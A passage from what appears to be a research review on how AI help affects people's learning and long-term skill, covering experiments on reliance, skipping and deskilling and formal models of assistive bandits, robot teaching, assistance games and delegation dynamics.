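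Liu and colleagues recognised this and repeated the experiment with 667 people, filtering them on a short test taken before any help was available. They also gave the unaided group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when the other group lost the AI, so that both groups saw their screen change. The filter removed about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The AI group answered 71% of questions correctly, against 77% for the unaided group. This gap of 0.20 standard deviations was less than half the first estimate. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, 201 people answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance exam. The AI group answered 76% correctly, against 89% for the unaided group (0.42 standard deviations), and skipped 8%, against 1%.

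In each experiment, the extra skips equal about half of the gap in correct answers (9 of 17 points, 3 of 6, and 7 of 13). Skipping would therefore explain only about half of the harm even if people would have solved all the extra problems they skipped. The rest could come from weaker effort on the problems they attempted, or from the practice they missed while GPT-5 was answering. The skip rate could also understate lost effort, because a careless guess counts as an attempt, or overstate it, because people may skip problems they can't do.

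The three designs differ in how easily lower effort could explain their results. It is a less natural explanation in Bastani and colleagues' classes, where the exam counted towards pupils' grades, and in Wu and colleagues' study, which paid 18 cents for each puzzle solved in the last phase. Liu and colleagues' experiments didn't reward success, so they are good at detecting a change in willingness to try but poor at isolating a change in ability.

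People in the AI group didn't all react alike either. In the second experiment, 61% said they had used GPT-5 mainly to get answers, 27% had used it for hints or clarification, and 12% hadn't used it. These groups solved 65%, 76% and 89% of the final problems, respectively, while the unaided group solved 77%. The people who didn't use GPT-5 did 12 percentage points better than the unaided group, although neither group got any help from it. That gap must come from who these people were, or from chance in a group of 37, and the short test at the start didn't reveal it. The same kind of selection could explain why people who used GPT-5 for hints did better than those who used it for answers, so these results don't establish that answers do the damage and hints are harmless. Liu and colleagues also say that this comparison is not necessarily causal.

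There is also some doubt about whether everyone who was supposed to work unaided did so. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin changed platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help during the test. If some did, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one, depending on which group cheated more.

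Liu and colleagues suggest that people give up because instant answers shift their sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary work starts to feel slow. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. The experiments didn't test either explanation. The difference matters because a shifted sense of time might reset by the next morning, and all three tests came immediately after the help ended, so they couldn't show whether the effect lasts.

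### When help leaves people better off

In some experiments, AI help raised later unaided performance. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports an experiment with 274 people across four areas of mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT gained 17%, and those with no help gained 1.85%. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

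Much of the contrast with the other studies comes from the no-help group, which learned almost nothing, so nearly any explanation was an improvement. Bastani and colleagues' comparison classes had notes, a textbook and a teacher's review of the topic. Wu and colleagues revealed the solution after each puzzle, and Liu and colleagues showed it after each wrong answer. These comparison groups practised under good conditions, which AI help could easily make worse. "Without AI" can mean practising productively or being stuck, and whether help harms learning depends heavily on which of these it replaces. The tenant, alone with a dictionary and a broken heater, could be in either position.

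The effect also depends on what people ask AI to do. In a proctored experiment, undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it, some with access to ordinary AI tools. Access raised their scores on an unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain was still there a week later. Their essays hardly improved while they had AI, but the ones they wrote unaided a week later were better in style and relevance. Students who had used AI to explain concepts showed larger delayed gains. Among those who had used it to generate text, the early gains in quality disappeared when they no longer had AI.

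In that experiment, 44% of the students used AI to explain difficult ideas, and only 16% used it to draft. Among Liu and colleagues' participants, 61% asked directly for the answer. The average effect of "access to AI" in any one study therefore depends partly on how its participants chose to use it, and the task influences that choice. People can copy the short answer to a fraction problem, but they have more reason to ask for an explanation when they are learning an unfamiliar topic and will be tested on it. Chatbots designed to steer people towards explanations are a separate case because they change what help is available.

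### Losing a skill that was already there

None of these experiments shows that people lost a skill. Liu and colleagues' first two may seem to, because most adults already know how to work with fractions. In the second, people who took answers from GPT-5 scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the initial test.

Ordinary forgetting is too slow to explain a drop within 15 minutes. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, cite earlier work that implies half-lives of weeks to months for cognitive skills that people stop using. With a half-life of three months, a skill would shrink by less than a hundredth of one per cent in 15 minutes. The initial test also used easy one-step problems, so scores could fall on later problems without any loss of skill. Missed practice and lower effort are much better explanations. Frigerio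 and colleagues write that the short-term experiments don't establish lasting losses.

To detect a loss of skill, researchers need people who already had the skill, a long enough period in which a machine did the work, and an unaided test before and after. Working endoscopists meet the first requirement. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a multicentre observational study of endoscopists' detection rates in colonoscopy after the introduction of AI, with the risk of deskilling in its title. Liu and colleagues class the evidence as correlational, since patients, workloads or staffing may change over the same months. Even a real decline could have two explanations. Doctors who have come to expect a machine to point things out may search less carefully when it is off, a habit that could disappear after a week of working alone. Or they may have lost perceptual skill, which would presumably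 take longer to rebuild.

A study can run for months without measuring whether people lose skills they already had. Researchers who followed secondary-school pupils found that after six months of using generative AI, homework scores had risen by 18% of their earlier average, and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. Scores in monthly exams had dropped by 20%, or 1.4 standard deviations, which is about seven times the effect in the Turkish classes. But the monthly exams covered recently taught material, so a pupil who learned less of each month's syllabus would do worse in every exam without forgetting anything she knew before.

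Surveys are even weaker evidence. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at one German institute three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Participants also attempted four math problems of increasing difficulty, and accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest to 48% on the hardest.

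That fall is across problems, not over time, so it mainly reflects how hard the problems were. Participants could use ChatGPT, so the scores measure assisted performance. The samples were small (21, 36 and 23 people), their membership changed between waves, and there was no comparison group. Hümmer and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and say that it can't support causal claims. The study documents how quickly AI became part of daily work in one place, and participants said they were less sure that they could prove a solution correct than that it was correct, but neither result shows what they could do without AI.

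### Putting numbers into a skill model

A simple model shows which of its parameters this evidence can fix. Let $p$ be reliance, the share of tasks that a person hands to the assistant, and let her skill change from $k$ to $k'$ over one period:

$$k' = k + g\,(1-k)\,[(1-p) + m\,p] - \ell\,p\,k$$

Here $g$ is the rate at which she learns from doing the task herself, and the factor $(1-k)$ means she learns less as she approaches full skill. How much she learns from a task with help, as a fraction of what she would learn from the same task without it, is $m$. The rate at which she loses skill is $\ell$, which applies to the tasks she no longer does.

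The experiments are most informative about $m$. In Wu and colleagues' study, the loss term is negligible over 20 minutes, so the gain with help divided by the gain without it estimates the term in square brackets. This ratio is 1.32/1.95, or about 0.68, with cheap help and 0.85 with expensive help. $m$ must be lower than the bracketed term, because many people worked alone for much of the time. For example, if people with cheap help effectively handed over half of their tasks, $m$ would be 0.36. This figure is rough and comes from differences that are barely distinguishable from chance. In the 2024 mathematics experiment, $m$ was well above 1 for the help that ChatGPT wrote.

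So a modeller shouldn't give AI help a single value of $m$, because $m$ varies with the form of help, with what the person would otherwise have done, and probably with how long they think before asking. Thinking time is hard to fit into the formula, since $p$ counts tasks the same way whether the person asks quickly or late.

Wu and colleagues also provide some information about $g$. Their unaided solvers nearly doubled their speed in under an hour, from 2.03 to 3.86 correct objects a minute. People who started with lower ability gained more, which fits the factor $(1-k)$. But logic puzzles are quick to learn, so this rate is not a reasonable estimate for written German or surgery.

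The formula doesn't include effort, which should enter separately in the step from skill to test score. If unaided performance is $k$ multiplied by an effort term $e$, Liu and colleagues' second experiment is consistent with $e$ falling to 0.92 and $k$ not changing. A modeller who fits the whole drop with $\ell$ would get a rate of loss per quarter of an hour and, by extrapolating it, predict that a week of AI use wipes out arithmetic skill.

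That leaves $\ell$ itself, over the months for which people use assistants, and recovery. The formula assumes that someone who returns to the task relearns it at the rate $g$, as if for the first time, but she may well be faster. None of the experiments described here measured how quickly people regained their skill once they went back to working alone. In the tenant's example, a 50% chance of relearning in each round raised the threshold for practice about tenfold.

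## How does the best help change when the person is still learning?

The formula for $k$ describes how skill responds to help, but it doesn't determine which help to give, especially when the helper can't see what the person has learned so far. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced that question to a problem simple enough to prove results about.

They start from the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about choosing between options with unknown payoffs. The name refers to a row of slot machines, each with one arm. In every round the player pulls an arm and sees what it pays. Pulling the arm that has paid best so far earns money now, while trying another gives information that may be worth more later. The assistive version splits this job between two players:

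1. The human suggests an arm, based on the pulls and payoffs she has seen.
2. The assistant sees the suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The human sees which arm it pulled and what it paid. The assistant never sees the payoff.

Suppose the tenant's heating keeps breaking, and she can report it to the landlord or the caretaker. She knows the landlord gets it repaired the same day 50% of the time. The caretaker would manage it 80% of the time, but she has never tried him. She tells the assistant whom to write to, but it can write to the other one instead. Only she finds out whether the heating is repaired that day.

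Neither player knows the reward parameters $\theta$, here the two success rates, though she would know them in the standard game. Only she gets direct evidence about them. The players try to minimise regret, the total shortfall compared with using the best option every time. Each message to the landlord adds 0.3 to the regret.

### Why a learner isn't just a noisy expert

If she already knew that the caretaker was better, and her only mistakes were random slips, the assistant could easily help her by following her most common suggestion. Suppose she suggests the caretaker 70% of the time. The count may mislead the assistant early on, but the chance of this falls exponentially as she makes more suggestions, so total regret stays finite however long they continue. With these numbers, Chan and colleagues' bound on it is about 3.6 repairs. In an ordinary bandit, no strategy can guarantee that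 regret grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The same counting rule can fail badly with a learner. Suppose she suggests whichever person has the better average so far, and starts out curious about the caretaker. Her first message to him has a 20% chance of failing. If it does, his average is 0 and the landlord's is 0.5, so she suggests the landlord. Before long the assistant has counted more suggestions for the landlord, and it writes only to the landlord. She gets no more results from the caretaker, so she never changes her mind, and the pair lose 0.3 repairs a round forever.

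The assistant mistakenly treats a hundred suggestions as a hundred pieces of evidence, when they all rest on one failed message. To avoid this, it can sometimes write to the caretaker regardless of what she suggests, say in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The share of rounds spent on these tests shrinks toward zero, but the tests never stop, so her averages approach the true rates. Chan and colleagues prove that a schedule of this kind eventually leads the pair to the best option, provided the person suggests the option with the best average more often than any other. The proof doesn't guarantee how soon this happens, and the schedule here includes only nine tests in the first thousand rounds.

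Recommendation systems can have a similar problem. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) models a system that offers a user two items per round and observes only which one she takes. She may misjudge the best item and reject it, and so never learn to judge it better. The paper's algorithm has regret that grows roughly as $T^{1/2+s}$ over $T$ rounds, where $s$ runs from 0 to ½ and is higher when the user's estimates improve more slowly. Ignoring constants, regret over 10,000 rounds is 100 at $s=0$ and 1,000 at $s=¼$. At $s=½$ it is 10,000, so the average regret per round does not fall.

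### Bad learners who are easy to help

"Win-stay-lose-shift" is a crude way to learn in which the person repeats an option if it just worked and switches if it didn't. In the landlord and caretaker example, she would abandon the caretaker after every failure, so she would keep writing to the landlord in about 29% of rounds, however long she continued.

But her suggestions reveal every payoff she sees. After the assistant writes to the caretaker, she suggests him again if the message worked and the landlord if it failed. The assistant can therefore run the best known bandit strategy as though it had seen the payoffs itself. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the best possible score for an ordinary bandit with success-or-failure payoffs.

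They also show that, in general, the assistant can choose wrongly with probability at most $f$ among $N$ options only if the person's suggestions carry at least $(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$ bits of information about which option is best. For four options and a 10% error rate, this is 0.8 bits. In their simulations, learners whose early choices carried more of this information tended to have lower regret with help (a correlation of −0.82).

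This qualifies the earlier point that the assistant learns more from a skilled person's choices. How much it learns depends on how clearly the person's choices reflect what she has seen, and a poor learner's choices can reflect this more clearly than a good learner's.

The result also shows how far assisted performance can differ from unaided performance. After a thousand rounds with an ideal assistant, the pair's choices are close to perfect, but the win-stay-lose-shift learner still follows the same rule. If the assistant disappears, she goes back to writing to the landlord 29% of the time.

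### What a wrong model of the learner costs

Chan and colleagues simulated games of 50 rounds with four options, whose success rates they drew at random between 0 and 1. Someone who knew the best option from the start would average 40 successes. They trained a separate neural network to assist each kind of simulated person, then paired each network with every kind, including those it hadn't trained with. The table gives the change in successes compared with the person playing alone.

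| How the person chooses | Helper with the correct model | Helper that assumes she already knows what is best | Helper with the worst wrong model of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 | −2.20 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | −2.21 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 | −1.53 |
| Favours options that might be good, with noise | +2.43 | +1.28 | −1.19 |
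| Near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

The near-optimal player does worse with help than alone, even when the helper has the correct model of her. Imperfect training explains this, because a helper that copied her would not have lowered her performance. The other four learners were paired with wrong models in 20 combinations, and in ten of these the person would have done better alone.

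Some helpers still did well with a wrong model of the learner. The one trained on learners that mostly choose the option with the best average helped all four imperfect learners. So a helper may not need exactly the right model of learning, but it is hard to tell in advance which errors are harmless. The learners are also simple rules that Chan and colleagues programmed, and nobody knows which of them, if any, resembles a real person. The simulations are good evidence that help can be sensitive to the model, but little evidence of how much real users would lose.

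In another version, the assistant starts each round by either choosing an option itself or letting the person choose. The trained assistant first tries the options evenly so that the person sees how much reward each one gives. It then lets her choose and watches. For the remaining rounds, it uses the option it has inferred to be best. When the assistant trains with someone who already knows the options' rewards, it skips the even trials because her choices are informative from the start.

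The exploring phase is a kind of teaching, but the assistant does it only so that her choices will give it useful information. Once it has that information, it takes over, as the standard helper does.

### Knowing what works and being able to do it

The person in this model learns which option is best but doesn't get better at carrying it out. Some skill consists of this kind of knowledge. For example, part of writing a good letter to a landlord is knowing which phrases work, and much of the analysis applies to that part. The helper's choices determine what the person can learn from, and a helper that treats her mistakes as random slips may leave her repeating them.

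The model describes other parts of skill poorly, for two reasons. In the model, she learns as much from an option the assistant chose as from one she chose herself ($m = 1$ in the skill formula). The Trio experiment suggests that $m$ is well below 1 when an assistant writes the code. The model also leaves out forgetting, so she loses nothing when the assistant makes all the choices in the last 20 rounds. Both assumptions understate how much her written German would suffer if the assistant took over.

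### When the helper can't take over

The assistant has a more lasting reason to teach if the person must make every decision herself. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, study a doctor who estimates a patient's risk of infection. An algorithm picks the tests, and the doctor interprets the results using her own beliefs about how much each test matters. If test $i$ should have weight $a_i$ and she gives it weight $h_i$, her expected squared error is

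$$\sum_{\text{tests not used}} a_i^2 \;+\; \sum_{\text{tests used}} (a_i - h_i)^2$$

In one example, the correct weights for three tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor uses 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Leaving out the first test adds 0.09 to the error, while using it adds 0.25 because she overreacts to it. For a single patient, the algorithm should therefore order only the second and third tests, for an error of 0.0925. An algorithm that ignored her beliefs about the weights would order all three and raise the error to 0.2525, which is worse than the 0.14 she would get with no tests.

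Now suppose she learns a test's true weight after using it once. Ordering all three tests gives a loss of 0.2525 for the first patient and zero afterwards. Ordering two gives a loss of 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one, because she never learns the weight of the most informative test. Over three patients, the total loss is 0.2525 with all three tests and 0.2725 with two, so teaching is already the better plan.

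If the helper discounts future rewards, teaching is better when the discount factor is above 0.64. If the person learns more slowly, so that each use of a test removes only a tenth of her remaining error about it, the factor has to be above 0.90. So an impatient helper will teach fast learners and work around slow ones, who then don't improve.

Noti and colleagues also prove that at least one best plan uses the same tests for every patient. If the difficult test is worth learning, delay only postpones the benefit. If it is worth staying with the familiar tests for one more patient, it is worth staying with them for good, since she keeps getting better at those too. Starting with easy tests and moving on to harder ones therefore has no advantage, but only because the model assumes that learning one test doesn't help with another, which isn't true of learning a language, where one part helps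 with the next.

A discount factor of 0.64 can also represent a 36% chance that the collaboration ends after each patient. On that reading, a helper that is likely to leave should teach less, whereas in the tenant's example a higher withdrawal chance $q$ was a reason to protect her skill. The results differ because Noti and colleagues count errors only until the collaboration ends, while the tenant's example includes the letters she writes after her assistant has gone. If the doctor's later patients also counted, the helper's likely departure would no longer be a reason to skip the lesson.

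Noti and colleagues find that moderate errors in the algorithm's model of the doctor do limited damage. If one test is much more valuable than another, a small error won't change which one the algorithm picks, and if they are nearly equal, picking the wrong one does little harm. This algorithm only picks the tests, whereas Chan and colleagues' assistant could override the person's choice. When that assistant's model of the person was wrong, the person often ended up worse off than with no help.

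### Fitting the rule of learning to data

All of these models assume some rule for how people learn. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, estimate the rule from behaviour instead. Their main case is someone steering an unfamiliar robot arm. She has an internal model of the arm, $z$, which might include how quickly it responds and whether it drifts to one side. The true values are $z^*$, and she steers better as $z$ gets closer to them, so $z$ is much nearer to skill than anything in the bandit. It changes according to

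$$z_{t+1} = f_L(z_0,\; x_{0:t+1},\; u^H_{0:t})$$

Her next internal model depends on the one she started with ($z_0$), everything she has seen the arm do, including its latest movement ($x_{0:t+1}$), and the commands she has given ($u^H_{0:t}$). The function $f_L$ describes how she learns. The robot influences her learning through $x$, because its actions change what she sees.

Nobody can observe $z$, so Tian and colleagues infer it from her commands. They assume that each command is roughly the best one for the arm as she currently imagines it. If she ignores a drift to the left, they interpret this as a sensible command for an arm that doesn't drift, whereas a standard model of a noisy human would treat it as a slip. They represent $f_L$ with a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies language models, and train it to make the observed commands as probable as possible. Computing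 her best command would generally require solving a new planning problem for every moment of every recording, so they approximate the arm's motion as linear and her goals as quadratic, which gives a formula for that command.

The robot then plans with a state that includes both the arm's position and $z$, the same step as replacing $s$ with $(s, k)$ in an assistance game. It acts through shared control, in which the arm executes a mixture of the two players' commands:

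$$u = \lambda u^R + (1-\lambda)u^H$$

The assistance level $\lambda$ was 0.5 in all experiments. When the robot's job was to teach, its reward was $-\lVert z - z^*\rVert^2 - \lVert u - u^H\rVert^2$, which penalises the robot when the person misunderstands the arm and when the robot departs from her command.

Tian and colleagues first tested this on simulated people, using 50 demonstrations per environment to fit $f_L$. The tasks were to keep a lunar lander upright and to steer an arm with a faulty motor. One type of learner adjusted after every observation, and the other only after a large enough surprise. In both tasks, the teaching robot corrected the learner's internal model faster than practice alone or random disturbances did, and about as fast as a robot that knew the true $f_L$. The teaching robot also stopped intervening once the learner understood the dynamics well enough, except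 with the second type of learner in the arm task. That learner ignored small discrepancies, so the robot had to keep intervening.

In other simulations, the robot's reward depended on completing the task with as little intervention as possible, not on the person's understanding. In one example, the person wanted to put an object in one of three trays, and only the robot could tell that just one had room. A robot that planned with $f_L$ pushed hard early on, which changed her mind and left it with less to do later. A robot that planned as if she couldn't learn pushed too weakly to persuade her, then stopped pushing and executed her commands.

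Here a penalty for intervening is enough to make teaching worthwhile, even though nobody values the person's understanding for its own sake. A penalty would also work in the tenant's example. If it were more than 0.15 for each letter the assistant wrote, leaving the letters to her would be the better plan. But the designer has to choose the size of the penalty, and a robot that changes people's goals is safe only if it is right about which goal is best, which Tian and colleagues assume.

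They then tested the teaching robot on real people. Twelve participants provided data for $f_L$ by steering a seven-jointed arm with hand gestures, without help. Ten others guided the arm around four targets in a diamond pattern, with and without the robot's teaching. Software made the arm drift in a different direction in each condition so that people couldn't reuse what they had learned. Each condition had three trials of about a minute.

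The robot taught by exaggerating the drift at first, so that people noticed it sooner. Their commands were significantly closer to the ideal ones with teaching than without (p = 0.001), but they didn't feel that they performed better (p = 0.69) or understood the arm better (p = 0.30). Pupils in the Turkish classes were similarly unaware that they had learned less.

This is encouraging evidence that a robot can plan around a fitted model of human learning, but it doesn't show how people perform unaided, because the study compared commands they gave while the robot was still altering the arm's movement. Someone might also adjust to a drifting arm for a minute without learning anything that lasts. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) separates these two effects, using one rule for how a person reacts now and another for how those reactions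 change over repeated encounters. For example, a driver might brake for an aggressive robot car today and drive more aggressively around it next month.

The fitted rule describes an average of 12 people with technical backgrounds, and a transformer needs far more data to cover people who learn in unusual ways. If someone is short-sighted in her planning rather than mistaken about the arm, the fit will wrongly attribute her behaviour to her internal model. Tian and colleagues warn that the robot could then influence her in unintended ways. In principle, $f_L$ could also represent forgetting, but recordings a few minutes long are too short to show what someone forgets over months.

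### When both sides run learning algorithms

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, published in July 2026, the human and the assistant both learn, and neither starts out knowing how the other will behave. In each round the human sees what she currently wants, $\theta_t$, and acts. The assistant sees her action and responds, and both see the reward. Suppose the tenant has three buttons for instructing her assistant and ten kinds of letter she might want. She has to learn which button to press for each kind of letter, while the assistant learns what to write for each button.

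Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues measure success by assistance regret, which compares the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight:

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H,\, \pi_R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_R; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^t, \pi_R^t; \theta_t)$$

Here $\pi_H^t$ and $\pi_R^t$ are the policies the players use in round $t$, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the best score that they aim for. The results use $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. If the best pair of policies would earn 0.9 a round, the players are guaranteed to eventually average at least about 0.57.

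With three buttons, the players have to find the three responses that together suit as many of her wants as possible. This is a version of the maximum coverage problem, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best solution unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

The human's algorithm works out a good joint plan from what she has wanted in the past, follows her half of it, and rarely changes plans. The assistant's algorithm adapts quickly when she changes. With these algorithms, regret (the total shortfall over $T$ rounds) grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets her announce a new plan through a sequence of actions, this improves to roughly $T^{1/2}$, the best possible rate. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall per round is about 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it.

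The human gains no skill in this process. Every action is available to her from the first round and always has the same effect. She changes only which action she uses to express each want, and in the game behind the 63% limit, her actions affect only what the assistant learns. Learning to work with an assistant is useful, but a private code shared with it is useless to her without it.

Assistance regret would also be a misleading score if her skill changed. It compares policies in hindsight on the same sequence of wants, which is fair only if the policies don't affect what comes next. The results require the wants to be fixed before play begins, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do well in general against an adversary who chooses them in response to earlier rounds.

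Suppose someone applied the same kind of replay to the tenant's skill, with an assistant whose letters are worth only 0.6. The assistant writes every letter for 100 months and earns 60. The tenant's own letters were worth 0.8 at first, but she lost her German after the first month, so the replay counts 0.8 for her once and 0.4 for each of the other 99 months, a total of 40.4. Because 60 is more than 40.4, the assistant has no regret by this measure, even though leaving the letters to her from the beginning would have earned 80.

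## Where do skill and reliance end up after long use?

In the models described so far, the assistant or the modeller decides how much of the work the person does. Most people who use AI tools decide this for themselves, partly by comparing the AI's work with their own. This can create a feedback loop. Someone who hands over more work gets less practice, so the AI's work looks better next to hers, and she hands over even more. The loop can also run in reverse, because practice makes the AI less useful to her. In 2026, several groups of theorists worked out where such loops end over months or years. Experiments on AI help have been too short to show this.

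### Two linked equations

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who faces a steady stream of similar tasks. She has skill $k$ and hands a share $p$ of the tasks to an AI with skill $a$. Both $k$ and $p$ change over time:

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = k(1-k)\,[(1-p)(1-k) - \Delta p k]$$

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\, p(1-p)\,[(1-k)^2 - (1-a)^2]$$

In the first equation, $(1-p)(1-k)$ is the skill she gains from doing tasks herself, which shrinks as she has less left to learn. The term $\Delta p k$ is the skill she loses through disuse, and $\Delta$ sets the strength of that loss. In the second equation, $(1-k)^2$ is her average error and $(1-a)^2$ is the AI's. Reliance rises when the AI's error is smaller than hers and falls when it is larger, at a speed set by $\kappa$. The factors $k(1-k)$ and $p(1-p)$ keep both quantities between 0 and 1. Huang and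 Vishnoi chose these factors for mathematical convenience and don't claim that people learn in exactly this way.

If reliance is fixed, her skill settles where practice and decay balance:

$$k = \frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p}$$

With $\Delta = 2$, someone who always hands over 30% of their tasks ends up with a skill of 0.54, and someone who always hands over 10% ends up at 0.82, whatever their initial skill.

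If reliance adapts, there are two stable outcomes. In one, the user becomes fully skilled and stops using the AI ($k=1$, $p=0$). In the other, she relies on the AI for everything and her skill falls to zero ($k=0$, $p=1$), where zero means the ability she would keep without practice.

A balance point also lies between these outcomes, at $k=a$ and $p=(1-a)/(1-a+\Delta a)$. For $a=0.5$ and $\Delta=2$, this is a skill of 0.5 and a reliance of one third. There she is exactly as good as the AI, so her reliance doesn't change, and she practises just enough to maintain her skill. But almost any small disturbance moves her towards one of the two stable outcomes. Mathematicians call this a saddle point. A curve through it separates the starting points that lead to high skill from those that lead to low skill. Huang and Vishnoi prove that someone who starts anywhere not on this curve cannot circle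 forever without reaching one of the two outcomes.

Suppose the tenant now writes in German every day, starting with a skill of 0.4. The table shows the results under the paper's default values ($a=0.5$, $\Delta=2$, $\kappa=3$), with time in arbitrary units.

| Time | Skill without AI | Skill and reliance, starting at 20% reliance | Skill and reliance, starting at 30% reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
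| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40, 20% | 0.40, 30% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50, 25% | 0.43, 41% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.58, 19% | 0.35, 65% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.76, 3% | 0.11, 99% |

When she starts by handing over 30%, her German improves slightly for a while, so she can't tell from early progress where she will end up. The tipping point is a reliance of about 24% for someone who starts with a skill of 0.4, about 15% for someone who starts at 0.3, and just over half for someone who starts at 0.7. Beginners can therefore end up with low skill after quite modest use, and practising independently before they start using the AI lowers this risk. Huang and Vishnoi also simulated people who judge the AI's advantage with some random error. Where people ended up then depended on chance if they started close to the tipping point, but there were still two possible outcomes.

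### Why better AI leads more people to low skill

Reliance keeps growing until the person outperforms the AI. A better AI takes longer to outperform, and she practises less in the meantime. Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising the AI's skill, $a$, never moves the boundary up, and that the boundary eventually passes every possible starting point as $a$ rises. For the tenant at 0.4, raising $a$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the tipping point from a reliance of about 24% to about 2%.

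Her reliance depends on how good she thinks the AI is. If she believes an AI with a skill of 0.5 has a skill of 0.8, her tipping point also falls to 2%, and she ends up relying completely on a mediocre tool. An AI that improves over time moves the boundary while she is learning, so someone who was on course for high skill can end up on course for complete reliance instead.

The high-skill outcome exists only because anyone who practises enough eventually becomes better than the AI. At $a=1$ nobody can, so reliance never falls, and everyone who starts out using the AI at all ends in the low-skill outcome. The result therefore depends on whether the person can overtake the AI at the task in question, and the number of tasks at which most people can't is growing.

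### How long the gains last

Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI will, after some point, perform worse with the AI's help than she would have if she had never used it. This applies even to people who end up highly skilled, because using the AI slowed their learning. The gains end no later than when an unaided learner with the same starting skill would have caught up with the AI.

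With an AI skill of 0.5, the tenant would catch up in 0.74 time units. With an AI skill of 0.9, she would need 10.9, nearly 15 times as long. If she starts at 30% reliance on the better AI, she stays ahead of her unaided self for almost all of that time. In a trial that ended at time 10, AI users would do better throughout, though their unaided skill would be under 0.1 by the end.

But the eventual loss in assisted performance can be small. Someone who relies entirely on the AI has an average error of $(1-a)^2$, where $a$ is the AI's skill, while the error of someone who learns unaided approaches zero. The gap is 0.25 for an AI skill of 0.5 but only 0.01 for an AI skill of 0.9, so with good AI, nearly all of the damage is to the user's unaided performance.

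In the model, skill can also recover fairly quickly. If the AI disappeared at time 10, the tenant in the last column of the table would return to a skill of 0.4 in about 2.2 time units. Her skill stays low because the AI is still available and better than she is, not because she has lost the ability to learn.

### Learning from the AI's work

The main version assumes that people learn nothing from tasks they hand over, which is the case $m=0$ in the earlier skill formula. In another version, the person also studies what the AI produces, and this pulls her skill towards the AI's level with strength $\nu$. Full reliance then leaves her with a skill of

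$$\frac{\nu a}{\nu + \Delta}$$

instead of zero. With $a=0.5$ and $\Delta=2$, this is 0.17 when $\nu=1$ and 0.25 when $\nu=2$. Huang and Vishnoi report that there are still two outcomes, and they describe the lower one as a low-skill regime.

How low skill ends up depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With an AI skill of 0.9 and $\nu=8$, someone who relied on the AI completely would keep a skill of 0.72, which many people would accept. In the ChatGPT experiment, people learned more from its explanations than they did alone, which suggests $\nu$ can be large for some kinds of help. The results for the plain chatbot in the Turkish classes suggest it can be close to zero. The same term also lowers the skill of anyone better than the AI, because her skill drifts towards the AI's level.

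### Ways to move the boundary

Huang and Vishnoi analyse three interventions, all within the model.

One change makes people cut back on AI help faster when they notice that they outperform the AI. At double the usual speed, more starting points lead to high skill. But the equations change only for people who are already better than the AI, so the boundary between starting points that lead to high skill and those that don't stays where it was for beginners, who are the most at risk.

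Another approach adds a penalty to every task the person hands over, which could come from friction in the software, a reward for practice, or her own self-control. The penalty makes the AI seem less skilled than it is. With a penalty of 0.21, an AI with a skill of 0.8 is exactly as tempting as one with a skill of 0.5 and no penalty, which raises the tenant's tipping point from 2% back to 24%.

The last is a penalty for AI-written work that a teacher detects, which counts the AI's error as $1-a$ instead of $(1-a)^2$. Even if the teacher catches every case, this has the same effect as lowering the AI's skill from 0.8 to 0.55, or from 0.95 to 0.78. Unlike a flat penalty, this one therefore weakens as AI improves, which is when people are most tempted to hand work over.

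### Workers who choose their effort

Reliance in Huang and Vishnoi's model drifts up or down without anyone planning it. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, from May 2026, instead has workers who weigh the value of their output against the cost of their effort. A worker's input is her effort $e$ plus a contribution $h(k, A)$ that depends on her skill $k$ and the amount of AI help $A$. Each extra unit of input adds less output than the one before, so there is a target $x^*$ beyond which more effort isn't worth its cost. She makes up whatever her skill and the AI leave short:

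$$e = \max(x^* - h(k, A),\, 0)$$

Workers move up a skill level at a rate $\lambda(e)$, which rises with effort, and slip back at a constant rate $\mu$. Over time, the share of workers at each level settles to a fixed value. Unlike in Huang and Vishnoi's model, this value is the same whatever levels workers start at.

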